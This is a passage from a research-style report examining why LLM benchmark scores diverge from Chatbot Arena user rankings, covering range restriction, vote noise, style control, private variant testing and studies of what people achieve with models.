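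Random error in the benchmark adds to the scatter. If 2% of the variance in a test's scores is noise and the standard deviation of the models' true scores shrinks to 30% of its former value, two such tests would correlate at only 0.82 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

### Measurements on closer models

Dubois and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 with Arena for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Within weeks, in April 2024, LMSYS measured 0.908 on 20 leading models, the first sign of a lower correlation. By the formula, a fall of this size requires the spread in ability to be 44% as wide as in the original set of models. Chance or the restriction to English votes may also explain part of the fall, but the judge and the instructions were the same, and Arena can't have changed much in a few weeks.

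Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, retested the main benchmarks on 23 newer models, using Arena ranks from 18 April 2025. Their main comparison uses Arena's style-controlled ranks, and an appendix repeats it without style control. They also included IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as formatting requirements. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores and use the style-controlled ranks. All figures are Spearman correlations.

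| Benchmark | All 23, style-controlled ranks | All 23, ordinary ranks | Top 12 models | Bottom 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.761 | 0.839 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.815 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.816 | 0.727 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.936 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| IFEval | 0.919 | 0.893 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The correlations for AlpacaEval and MixEval-Hard are well below the 0.98 and 0.96 their developers reported, with either Arena ranking. Length control did not help in either comparison, although the differences from the raw score are too small to show that it did harm. IFEval correlated best with the style-controlled ranks, although its developers designed it to test whether models follow precise instructions, not to predict user votes.

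Splitting the 23 models into a stronger and a weaker group lowers every benchmark's correlation in both groups. The judge, answers and Arena votes stay the same, so the fall must come from the choice of models. It is steepest among the top 12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, had the fourth-best Arena rank of the 23, but it scored 46.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, below Gemma 2 27B (47.4%), which ranked 40 places lower in the Arena. With only 12 models, the correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the exact figures mean little.

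Errors in the Arena ratings could also cause some of the disagreement between close models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges' rankings of 18 models with Arena's, and removed most of these errors by dropping every pair of models whose Arena confidence intervals overlapped. In every remaining pair, users had clearly preferred one model. The paper then calculated Kendall's τ on all of these pairs and on smaller and smaller sets of close ones.

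Agreement still fell sharply for almost every judge. With AlpacaEval's instructions and GPT-4o as the judge, τ was 0.25 lower for pairs about 40 Arena points apart, which means the judge put another 12 or 13 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. At that gap, users prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. Noise in the votes can't be the main reason for the fall, so the benchmarks are too imprecise to rank models this close together.

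A cheap measure from 2025 gives an idea of how large such errors are in Arena points. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, asked 24 language models to judge answers by other models, and scored each judge only on how consistently it favored the same model in a pairing. If a judge picks one model with probability p, the variance of its choices is p(1 − p), and its score is

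$$\text{consistency}=1-4\,\overline{p(1-p)},$$

where the bar means the average over all pairings. A judge that splits its choices evenly gets 0, and one that always picks the same model in each pairing gets 1. The method never checks whether the judge's choices were right. Its scores nevertheless had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Arena ratings, which ranged from 1008 to 1315.

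The models fell into three rough clusters. The correlation was 0.74 within the weakest cluster, 0.76 within the middle one and only 0.12 within the strongest. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that the clusters are small. If the strongest cluster had eight models, the confidence interval for 0.12 would run from about −0.6 to 0.8, which includes the other two values. The result is consistent with range restriction, but it does not prove that the method fails completely among top models.

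Predicting a model's Arena rating from its consistency score gave an average error of 35 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 44 points. The method would then put two models in the right order nearly always when they are 300 points apart, about 95% of the time when they are 100 points apart, and about 66% of the time when they are 25 points apart. An error of 35 points is small compared with a 300-point range, but it is larger than the gaps between many neighbors on the leaderboard.

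### How the choice of models changes agreement

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024) compared model rankings across more than 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It measured how well the benchmarks agreed on random sets of models and on sets of neighbors in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh. For the same number of models, the benchmarks agreed less on neighbors, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

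Small sets of models gave unstable correlations even when the models were chosen at random, with the standard deviation of Kendall's τ approaching 0.25. Depending on the models, τ between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, so a developer could report good or poor agreement for the same benchmark by choosing different models. The correlation also depended on the reference. On 20 random models, AlpacaEval's τ was 0.82 with Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench.

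The BenchBench team recommends using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range, and reporting separate results for sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighboring models. It also recommends comparing a new benchmark with an average of several established ones and judging the correlation against what other benchmarks achieve, because a fixed threshold such as 0.8 means different things for different sets of models. Following the recommendations on models, reference benchmarks and threshold together reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

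Some of this advice is less useful for predicting user preference. An average of several benchmarks is a more stable reference than Arena, but it measures what the benchmarks have in common, which may not be what users like. Choosing models at random from the full range also gives a steadier correlation, but that correlation is high, and the results for neighboring models are closer to what a developer choosing between two similar models needs to know.

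### Leading models in 2026

Recent measurements on leading models show weaker agreement than those from 2024. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. Like AlpacaEval, this benchmark compares every model with one baseline, called the anchor. The team tried each of the 22 models as the anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's, which means that 74% of model pairs were in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. In 2024, the first version of Arena-Hard had reached 0.80, or 90% of pairs, on 20 models.

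The anchor explains only a small part of the disagreement. The team also had the judge compare every model with every other on all the prompts. The anchor-based rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with this full comparison, which means they agreed on 95% of pairs. If a ranking differs from the users' ranking on 26% of pairs and from the full comparison on 5%, the full comparison must still differ from the users' ranking on at least 21%.

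The correlation may fall partly because there are too few prompts to separate models that are close in ability, since the full comparison used the same 750. A prompt helps to separate two models only if their results against the anchor differ. When the anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, it beat all the others on about 500 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help to separate the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that confirming a 55% to 45% advantage takes 617 informative prompts. That requires 1,012 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,372 with the worst, both more than the benchmark has. Confirming a 60% to 40% advantage takes only 251 to 341 prompts in total.

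Developers often don't check whether such small differences are real. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists public scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU, next to Arena scores from 10 June 2026. Six models appear in both lists.

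| Model | MMLU-Pro (%) | MMLU-Pro rank | Arena score | Arena rank among the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2 | 1 | 1474 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8 | 2 | 1492 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4 | 3 | 1498 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 91.5 | 4 | 1457 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7 | 5 | 1471 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 85.2 | 6 | 1434 | 6 |

The top three models are in opposite order on the two lists. The Spearman correlation over all six is still 0.71, because both lists put the same three models in the top half and the same one last, but with only six models this is not statistically significant. The Arena scores span only 64 points, compared with 360 in the 2024 comparison by Ni and colleagues. If the spread had shrunk in the same proportion, the formula would reduce MMLU's earlier correlation of 0.83 to about 0.26. The observed 0.71 is higher, but six models are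 too few to show that MMLU-Pro's true correlation is above 0.26.

### Which causes the data can separate

A narrower range of model ability lowers every benchmark's correlation, but other things also changed after 2024. The best models came close to the top score on some tests. Test questions may have leaked into training data, and developers may have trained their models for particular benchmarks. The LLM judges became outdated relative to the models they judged, and Arena introduced style control and attracted different voters. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower correlations mainly to the stronger models in their study.

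Range restriction contributes, since splitting one set of models in two lowered all the correlations, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for AlpacaEval. For range restriction alone to lower the correlation from 0.98 to 0.815, the figure for the ordinary Arena ranks, the spread of the models would have to shrink to 29% of what it was. That seems unlikely, because the 23 models ranged from 10th to 119th place on Arena and included Tülu 2 70B, which was also among the 20 models in the 2024 test by LMSYS. Chance makes this argument less certain. If the correlations were 0.96 and 0.92, which are about the values within the two confidence intervals that most favor range restriction, a spread of 70% would be enough.

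Arena-Hard's correlation with the ordinary Arena ranks was 0.936 on the same 23 models, about the same as its developers found in 2024. A cause that affected all benchmarks equally would have lowered this correlation too, so AlpacaEval and MixEval-Hard probably have problems of their own.

#### Saturation

Saturation can't explain the lower correlations for MixEval-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval, because the best scores in the 2025 test were only 66.0% and 57.0%, respectively. It is a more plausible cause for MMLU-Pro in 2026, where the top three models all score above 92% and are within two percentage points of one another. Those models are also within 24 Arena points of one another, so six pairs of scores aren't enough to tell whether saturation or the narrow range matters more. A harder test of the same subjects would help, because it would reveal any differences that saturation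 had hidden.

#### An outdated judge

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard used the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as their default judge, so the judge's age alone doesn't explain why only AlpacaEval's correlation fell so much. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the Arena-Hard answers. Switching to the newer judge raised the correlation with the style-controlled ranks from 0.905 to 0.911 and slightly lowered the correlation with the ordinary ranks. The newer judge also ranked an earlier version of GPT-4o first, which suggests a bias toward answers like its own.

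The prompts seem to matter more. Gao and colleagues kept the models and the judge the same and changed only the prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o as the judge, Arena-Hard's prompts gave a higher correlation than AlpacaEval's in all twelve ways of scoring and combining the verdicts. Gao and colleagues write that this is always the case, but their table has exceptions when Llama 3.1 70B is the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and their simplest method of comparing pairs, the correlation was 0.94 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.88 on AlpacaEval's. Arena-Hard's prompts are more difficult and technical, which fits the earlier result with demanding WildChat prompts.

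#### Contamination and training for the test

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions, and possibly the answers. A developer can also train a model for a benchmark without using its questions, for example by training it on similar questions or teaching it a style that the judge scores highly. Either practice can change the ranking and lower the correlation, but only when some models gain more than others.

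MixEval-Hard's questions come from older public benchmarks, so contamination is an obvious concern. Llama 3.1 70B tied with GPT-4o on it at 62.2%, although GPT-4o ranked 39 places higher on Arena. Contamination could explain the tie, but the Llama model may also be good at factual questions and write answers that users like less. Style accounts for some of the disagreement, because MixEval-Hard's correlation was 0.816 with the style-controlled ranks and only 0.727 with the ordinary ones. A benchmark with an answer key gives no credit for style. AlpacaEval's raw score correlated better with the ordinary ranks, probably because its judge and Arena's voters reward some of the same stylistic features.

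*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark that uses fresh questions to limit contamination, shows broadly the same trend as Arena, but some models do noticeably better on one than on the other. Benchmarks and users can therefore disagree even when leaked questions are unlikely to be the reason. To measure how much contamination contributes to this disagreement, researchers would need to score the same models on old and new questions of equal difficulty.

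Training for the test is just as hard to identify. Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 30.0% to 22.6%, but ranked ten places lower on Arena. Arena-Hard put the two in the same order as users did. These scores could mean that Google trained Gemma to write the kind of answer that AlpacaEval's judge prefers, or that AlpacaEval's easier instructions hide the weaknesses of a small model.

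#### A changed Arena

Style control can't explain AlpacaEval's lower correlation, since the correlation with Arena ranks without style control was also far below 0.98. Other changes to Arena are harder to rule out. Its users in 2025 may have asked different questions and liked different answers from those in early 2024, which would lower the correlation even if AlpacaEval had stayed as accurate. The clearest test would be to keep the models and their benchmark scores fixed, and compare those scores with Arena ratings from 2024 votes alone and from 2025 votes alone. Liu and colleagues used Arena ratings from a single date, and many of their 23 models did not exist when Dubois and colleagues made the original comparison.

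## What Chatbot Arena votes measure and how far they can be trusted

When a benchmark disagrees with Chatbot Arena, the Arena ratings may be at fault. The votes contain random errors, the voters are not typical of chatbot users in general, and some developers have had more chances than others to find a version of their model that voters like.

### Votes compared with expert judgments

For its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS had Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judge 160 randomly chosen comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts did not know which model wrote each answer, checked facts with a search engine, and took three to five minutes per comparison. They agreed with the original voter 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. LMSYS attributes most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual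 errors.

These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons whoever judged them. Against Llama-2-13B, users preferred it 81.2% of the time and Expert 1 89.4%. If both had chosen at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 74.6% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The table compares the observed agreement with this baseline, calculated from the published win rates.

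| Judges | Llama-2-13B, observed | Llama-2-13B, baseline | GPT-3.5-Turbo, observed | GPT-3.5-Turbo, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Users and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

Agreement between users and experts exceeded the baseline by at most 12 percentage points, and in one case fell slightly below it. How ties are counted could change these figures slightly, but a single vote is still a weak predictor of which answer an expert would choose.

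The votes are more reliable for ranking models. Users and both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to each opponent by a wide margin, users in 76% to 81% of comparisons and experts in 82% to 89%. The users' smaller margin is consistent with careless votes pulling win rates toward 50%. But these pairs were easy to rank, so the results don't show that voters and experts would agree on two models of similar strength, where a shared taste among voters could decide the order.

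### What the voters ask

LMSYS also sorted the site's prompts into 600 topic clusters, from poetry to medical questions. The largest, on wordplay, held only 1% of the prompts. The gap between models varies greatly by topic. When an LLM judged the answers, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B on 96.7% of sampled prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53.3% of those about movie recommendations. A model's Arena score therefore depends on the mix of topics. LMSYS expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers. In data from mid-2025, 26% of prompts involved coding, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

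Many prompts are also repeats. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that about 20% of roughly 197,000 single-turn prompts the site had sent to Cohere's models were duplicates or near-duplicates. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site tightened its limits on repeated prompts in July 2025, and these then filtered out about 10% of all votes. That month it also strengthened its filter for prompts meant to reveal a model's name, and in September 2025 it added a filter for users whose votes look arbitrary.

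A rating system that counts a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang et al., 2025) found that ties were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated very easy and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. Many ties may therefore mean only that the question was too easy to separate the models.

### Style control

Arena's voters tend to favor long, formatted answers, and the site offers ratings that adjust for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

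$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\mathrm{logistic}\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\right).$$

Here β is a model's strength and each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens, number of headers, number of lists or number of bold phrases. For a feature with values f_A and f_B, z is a normalized version of

$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}.$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates the strengths β and the style coefficients γ together, and the adjusted leaderboard uses only β. AlpacaEval's length correction works on the same principle but estimates a separate length effect for each model, whereas style control uses one set of coefficients for all models.

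The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer that is one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points. An answer that is one standard deviation higher in lists wins 51% of the time. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, because longer answers also contain more formatting.

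The table shows how the ranks of some models moved in August 2024. Models share a rank when the votes can't separate them.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Although length has by far the largest coefficient, adjusting for formatting alone moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone. A coefficient measures how strongly voters respond to a feature, but a model's rank also depends on how much its answers differ from its rivals' in that feature.

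Arena made style control its default view in May 2025. In August it went back to ordinary ratings for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes there differently.

Grok-2 mini's fall from 6th to 18th place has two possible explanations. Voters may have mistaken long, neatly laid-out answers for good ones, or they may have rightly preferred answers that explained more and were easier to read, in which case the adjustment takes away credit the model had earned. The regression can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, which is consistent with either explanation.

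In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes, which gives some support to the less flattering explanation. The result doesn't show how much of the length effect on Arena comes from voters misjudging answers. A direct test would randomly show users plain or formatted versions of the same content, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of this kind.

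The ordinary ratings are the natural standard for a developer who wants to know which answers people will pick. The adjusted ratings are closer to a ranking by content, but they may undervalue a model that explains things fully.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public release took second place on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public model gave shorter answers and lacked the Arena version's many emojis, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labeled the Arena version experimental, but the site said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the leaderboard, where TechCrunch reported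 it in 32nd place.

A study that matches benchmark scores to votes by model name could have paired the public Maverick's MMLU score with the experimental version's Arena score, and so compared two different models. Tone probably helped the experimental version as well. When *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) adjusted the ratings for emotional tone and emojis, experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell while Claude 3.7 rose.

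Meta had also tested many other versions. The site let developers test variants under code names and publish only the one they chose. Singh and colleagues audited data on 243 models and about two million comparisons, and counted 27 private Meta variants on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4. Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, as the paper discloses.

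Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical. Suppose several copies of one model each get a rating with a random error whose standard deviation is s. On average, the highest rating will exceed the true one by 0.56s for two copies, 1.54s for ten and 2.25s for fifty. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, s is about 6 points, so the best of fifty would be rated about 14 points too high. In its reply to the audit, Arena gave a similar estimate of 11 points for fifty tests with 3,000 votes, and said the error disappears as new votes come in.

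The audit's larger figures come from simulations. One passage gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, and another gives about 100 points from 10. Arena objected, fairly, that these numbers depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily.

Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and that gap probably reflects some real difference between the versions.

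Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. This is reasonable for the part of the gain that isn't luck, but "best" here means best liked by Arena's voters. In the simple model used earlier for *RSI Arena*, choosing versions this way can raise v, the part of the user rating that the benchmark doesn't measure, without raising general ability. If some developers select among 27 variants and others submit only one, the correlation between benchmarks and votes will tend to fall, even though every vote is honest.

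### Unequal access to data

The site also gives some developers more data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all comparisons, ten times the maximum for the startup Reka.

Part of the dispute over these figures is about definitions. Arena objected to the audit's figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the audit's open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena also says that it shows the strongest models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

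To find out whether the data helps, the auditors trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on different mixtures. They then measured each copy's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena-Hard win rate more than doubled, while MMLU fell slightly. Arena replied that no human votes were involved, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on Arena itself. The auditors relied on Arena-Hard's published 98.6% correlation with Arena, but in *RSI Arena* a retrained model's benchmark gains were almost unrelated to changes in its user rating. The training probably helped with real users too, since the prompts come from the same site, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

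### What the site changed

The audit's main recommendation was to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena has done neither. Its April 2026 policy still allows developers to test multiple variants, and Arena shares private test results only with the developer.

LMArena did adopt some smaller changes. The audit had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. In September 2025 it began marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. This is stricter than its first proposal, which applied only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. When a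 developer picks the highest-scoring of several versions, new votes correct for luck in that version's score, but they don't remove any advantage from choosing the version voters like best.

### One ranking for many kinds of voters

A single leaderboard assumes that one order of models suits everybody reasonably well. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, question this with about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that for each such vote another user chose the other way between the same two models. (Their abstract says nearly two thirds.)

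This figure is less worrying than it sounds, because it doesn't require any disagreement between groups. With a lead of 100 Arena points, the better model in a pair wins 64% of the votes. The 36% for the other model cancel an equal number, which removes 72% of all the votes. Moondra and colleagues also note that the top 50 models on the site in May 2026 were within 50 points of one another, and give the first model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth. By Arena's formula it should be 57%, though that is still a small advantage.

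Their results by language are more informative. In rankings based on votes from a single language family, the five leading models moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4, one of the five, came last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of these movements must be noise, because the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than one per model. But random groups of votes showed much smaller differences between models than language groups did, which suggests language has a real effect.

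Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. They count a vote as covered if any ranking in the set predicts it well enough. At a threshold where the single ranking covered 21% of the votes, five rankings covered 96%. This measure favors larger sets. For example, a ranking with large gaps between models, combined with its exact reverse, would cover nearly every vote without describing any real group of users.

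Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian or Chinese could gain from this change without improving, if it was still on the site. Singh and colleagues also simulated four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because its old results still counted but it could not compete on the newer tasks.

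Scores also depend on when in a conversation people vote. Since May 2025, users have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's 2025 data came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model.

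A similar effect appeared in 2026, when the site began to turn some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Since May 2026 the rating formula has included a term for each bias. The prompts in these comparisons are also longer and harder, so the standard researchers compare benchmarks against changed again.

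### How noise in the ratings limits a correlation

Random errors in the votes lower the correlation with any benchmark, however good it is. Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, worked out by how much in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{rel}_B\times\text{rel}_A}.$$

The reliability of a set of scores (rel) is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the models rather than random error. B stands for the benchmark and A for Arena.

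Suppose the Arena ratings of a group of close competitors have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 6. The error accounts for 36/144, or a quarter, of the variance, so the ratings have a reliability of 0.75. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.90 and the true correlation is also 0.90, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.90 × √(0.75 × 0.90), or 0.74. Even if the true correlation were perfect, they would observe only about 0.82.

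The same error hardly matters for the models of 2024. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 80 points, an error of 6 points leaves a reliability above 0.99, so noise in the votes can't explain why MMLU reached only 0.83 in the comparison by Ni and colleagues. The error matters more among today's leading models, although Gao and colleagues found that agreement fell for close pairs even when users had clearly preferred one of the two.

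The formula accounts only for random errors. If all voters are swayed by emojis, the ratings can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. A bias that an LLM judge shares with the voters can even raise the correlation.

### What people achieve with a model

A vote records which answer a user preferred, usually within minutes of reading it. Some researchers have instead measured whether a model helped people do a task, which developers often care about more.

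For *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues built a website where programmers solved coding tasks with a language model, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat. They randomly assigned each programmer to one of the models or to none. The study eventually covered 243 programmers and seven models.

In the first round, with 213 programmers and six models, programmers without a model averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 models were 78 seconds faster, those with the larger CodeLlama models were 64 seconds faster, and those with the smaller CodeLlama models were 10 seconds slower. Only the GPT-3.5 speedup was statistically significant, and programmers did not complete significantly more tasks with any model.

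Standard coding benchmarks ranked the three kinds of model in the same order as programmers' working speed did, but three rankings would match by chance one time in six. The sizes of the gaps didn't match. GPT-3.5 scored far above the larger CodeLlama on the benchmarks but saved programmers only 14 seconds more per task. Mozannar and colleagues also measured preference by recording how often programmers accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat. These measures correlated with how helpful programmers said the model was, but not with how fast they worked. In this study, then, benchmarks predicted working speed better than preference did.

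In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between models' test scores and the results people got using them. They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to say what condition might be involved and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

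| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Two problems in the conversations help explain why. Many participants left out important symptoms, and people often didn't include the right condition in their final answer even when a model had mentioned it. A benchmark that gives the model a complete description doesn't test whether users report the important symptoms or use a correct suggestion.

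Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. The models did well on medical exam questions on the same topics, but their scores did not predict how well people did when using them. Simulating patients with another language model didn't help much either, because the simulated patients got better results than real people and their results only weakly matched.

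The study shows that a high medical benchmark score can badly overstate how well people will do with a model. A rank correlation would not reveal this, because if every model's users scored 60 points lower than the model did alone, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. The study included only three models, so it can't show whether medical benchmarks rank models correctly.

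## The Talk Arena experiment: twenty speech benchmarks against user votes

Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran a user test similar to those described so far, but with spoken requests instead of typed ones. On their site, Talk Arena, people spoke a request, read replies from two anonymous systems and voted for the better one. The team compared the ranking from these votes with scores on 20 speech benchmarks. No benchmark had a Spearman correlation (ρ) with the user ranking above 0.49 or a Kendall correlation (τ) above 0.33, whereas the paper cites figures above 0.8 for text models. Users cast thousands of votes, but on only six systems, which is too few to settle whether any one benchmark predicts preference well.

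### Six systems and 7,500 votes

Five of the six are large audio models, meaning language models that take sound directly as input. The sixth is a speech pipeline in which OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the speech and Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small text-only model from Meta, answers the transcript. Llama never receives the speaker's tone of voice or accent.

The last column of this table shows how often each system ranked in the top three of the nine benchmarked systems across 14 kinds of speech task.

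| System | Type | Place in user votes | Top-three places in benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Llama 3 8B | Speech pipeline | 1 | 1 |
| DiVA | Open audio model, trained to imitate a text model | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | Commercial audio model (OpenAI) | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Commercial audio model (Google) | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Open audio model with Chinese training data | 5 | 8 |
| Typhoon 1.5 | Open audio model with Thai training data | 6 | 7 |

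The two systems users liked most ranked in the top three on the fewest benchmarks. Some of the researchers had helped build DiVA or Typhoon, but voters did not know which system wrote which answer, and one of those two systems came last in the vote.

To limit costs, Li and colleagues tested only the six models with the best benchmark results on users. They left out three models, including PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, which scored 25.7 and 6.4 on following spoken instructions. The six they tested all scored at least 54.4. Users would probably have disliked PandaGPT and NExT-GPT too. Leaving them out narrowed the range of ability, which probably lowered the correlations.

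The team recruited 484 people in the United States through the survey platform Prolific, all of whom had used chatbots before, and paid them $2.50 for ten votes. Participants could ask for anything they would expect from a voice assistant, and the site suggested no tasks. After each request they read two text answers in random order, chose one or declared a tie, and could explain their choice in writing or speech. Participants asked no follow-up questions, so every vote concerns a single turn.

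The six systems form 15 pairs. Fifty participants per pair cast ten votes each, for a total of 500 votes per pair and 7,500 overall. If the votes were independent, each pair's win rate would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because one person's ten votes on the same two systems are likely to be similar.

The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, with a tie counted as half a win. The team reports e to the power of each system's strength, rather than converting the strengths to the chess scale as Chatbot Arena does. A system's chance of beating another is therefore its own rating divided by the sum of the two. The paper's plot of the ratings runs from 0.4 to 1.4, and even a system at the top of that scale would beat one at the bottom only 78% of the time.

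### What people asked for and why they voted

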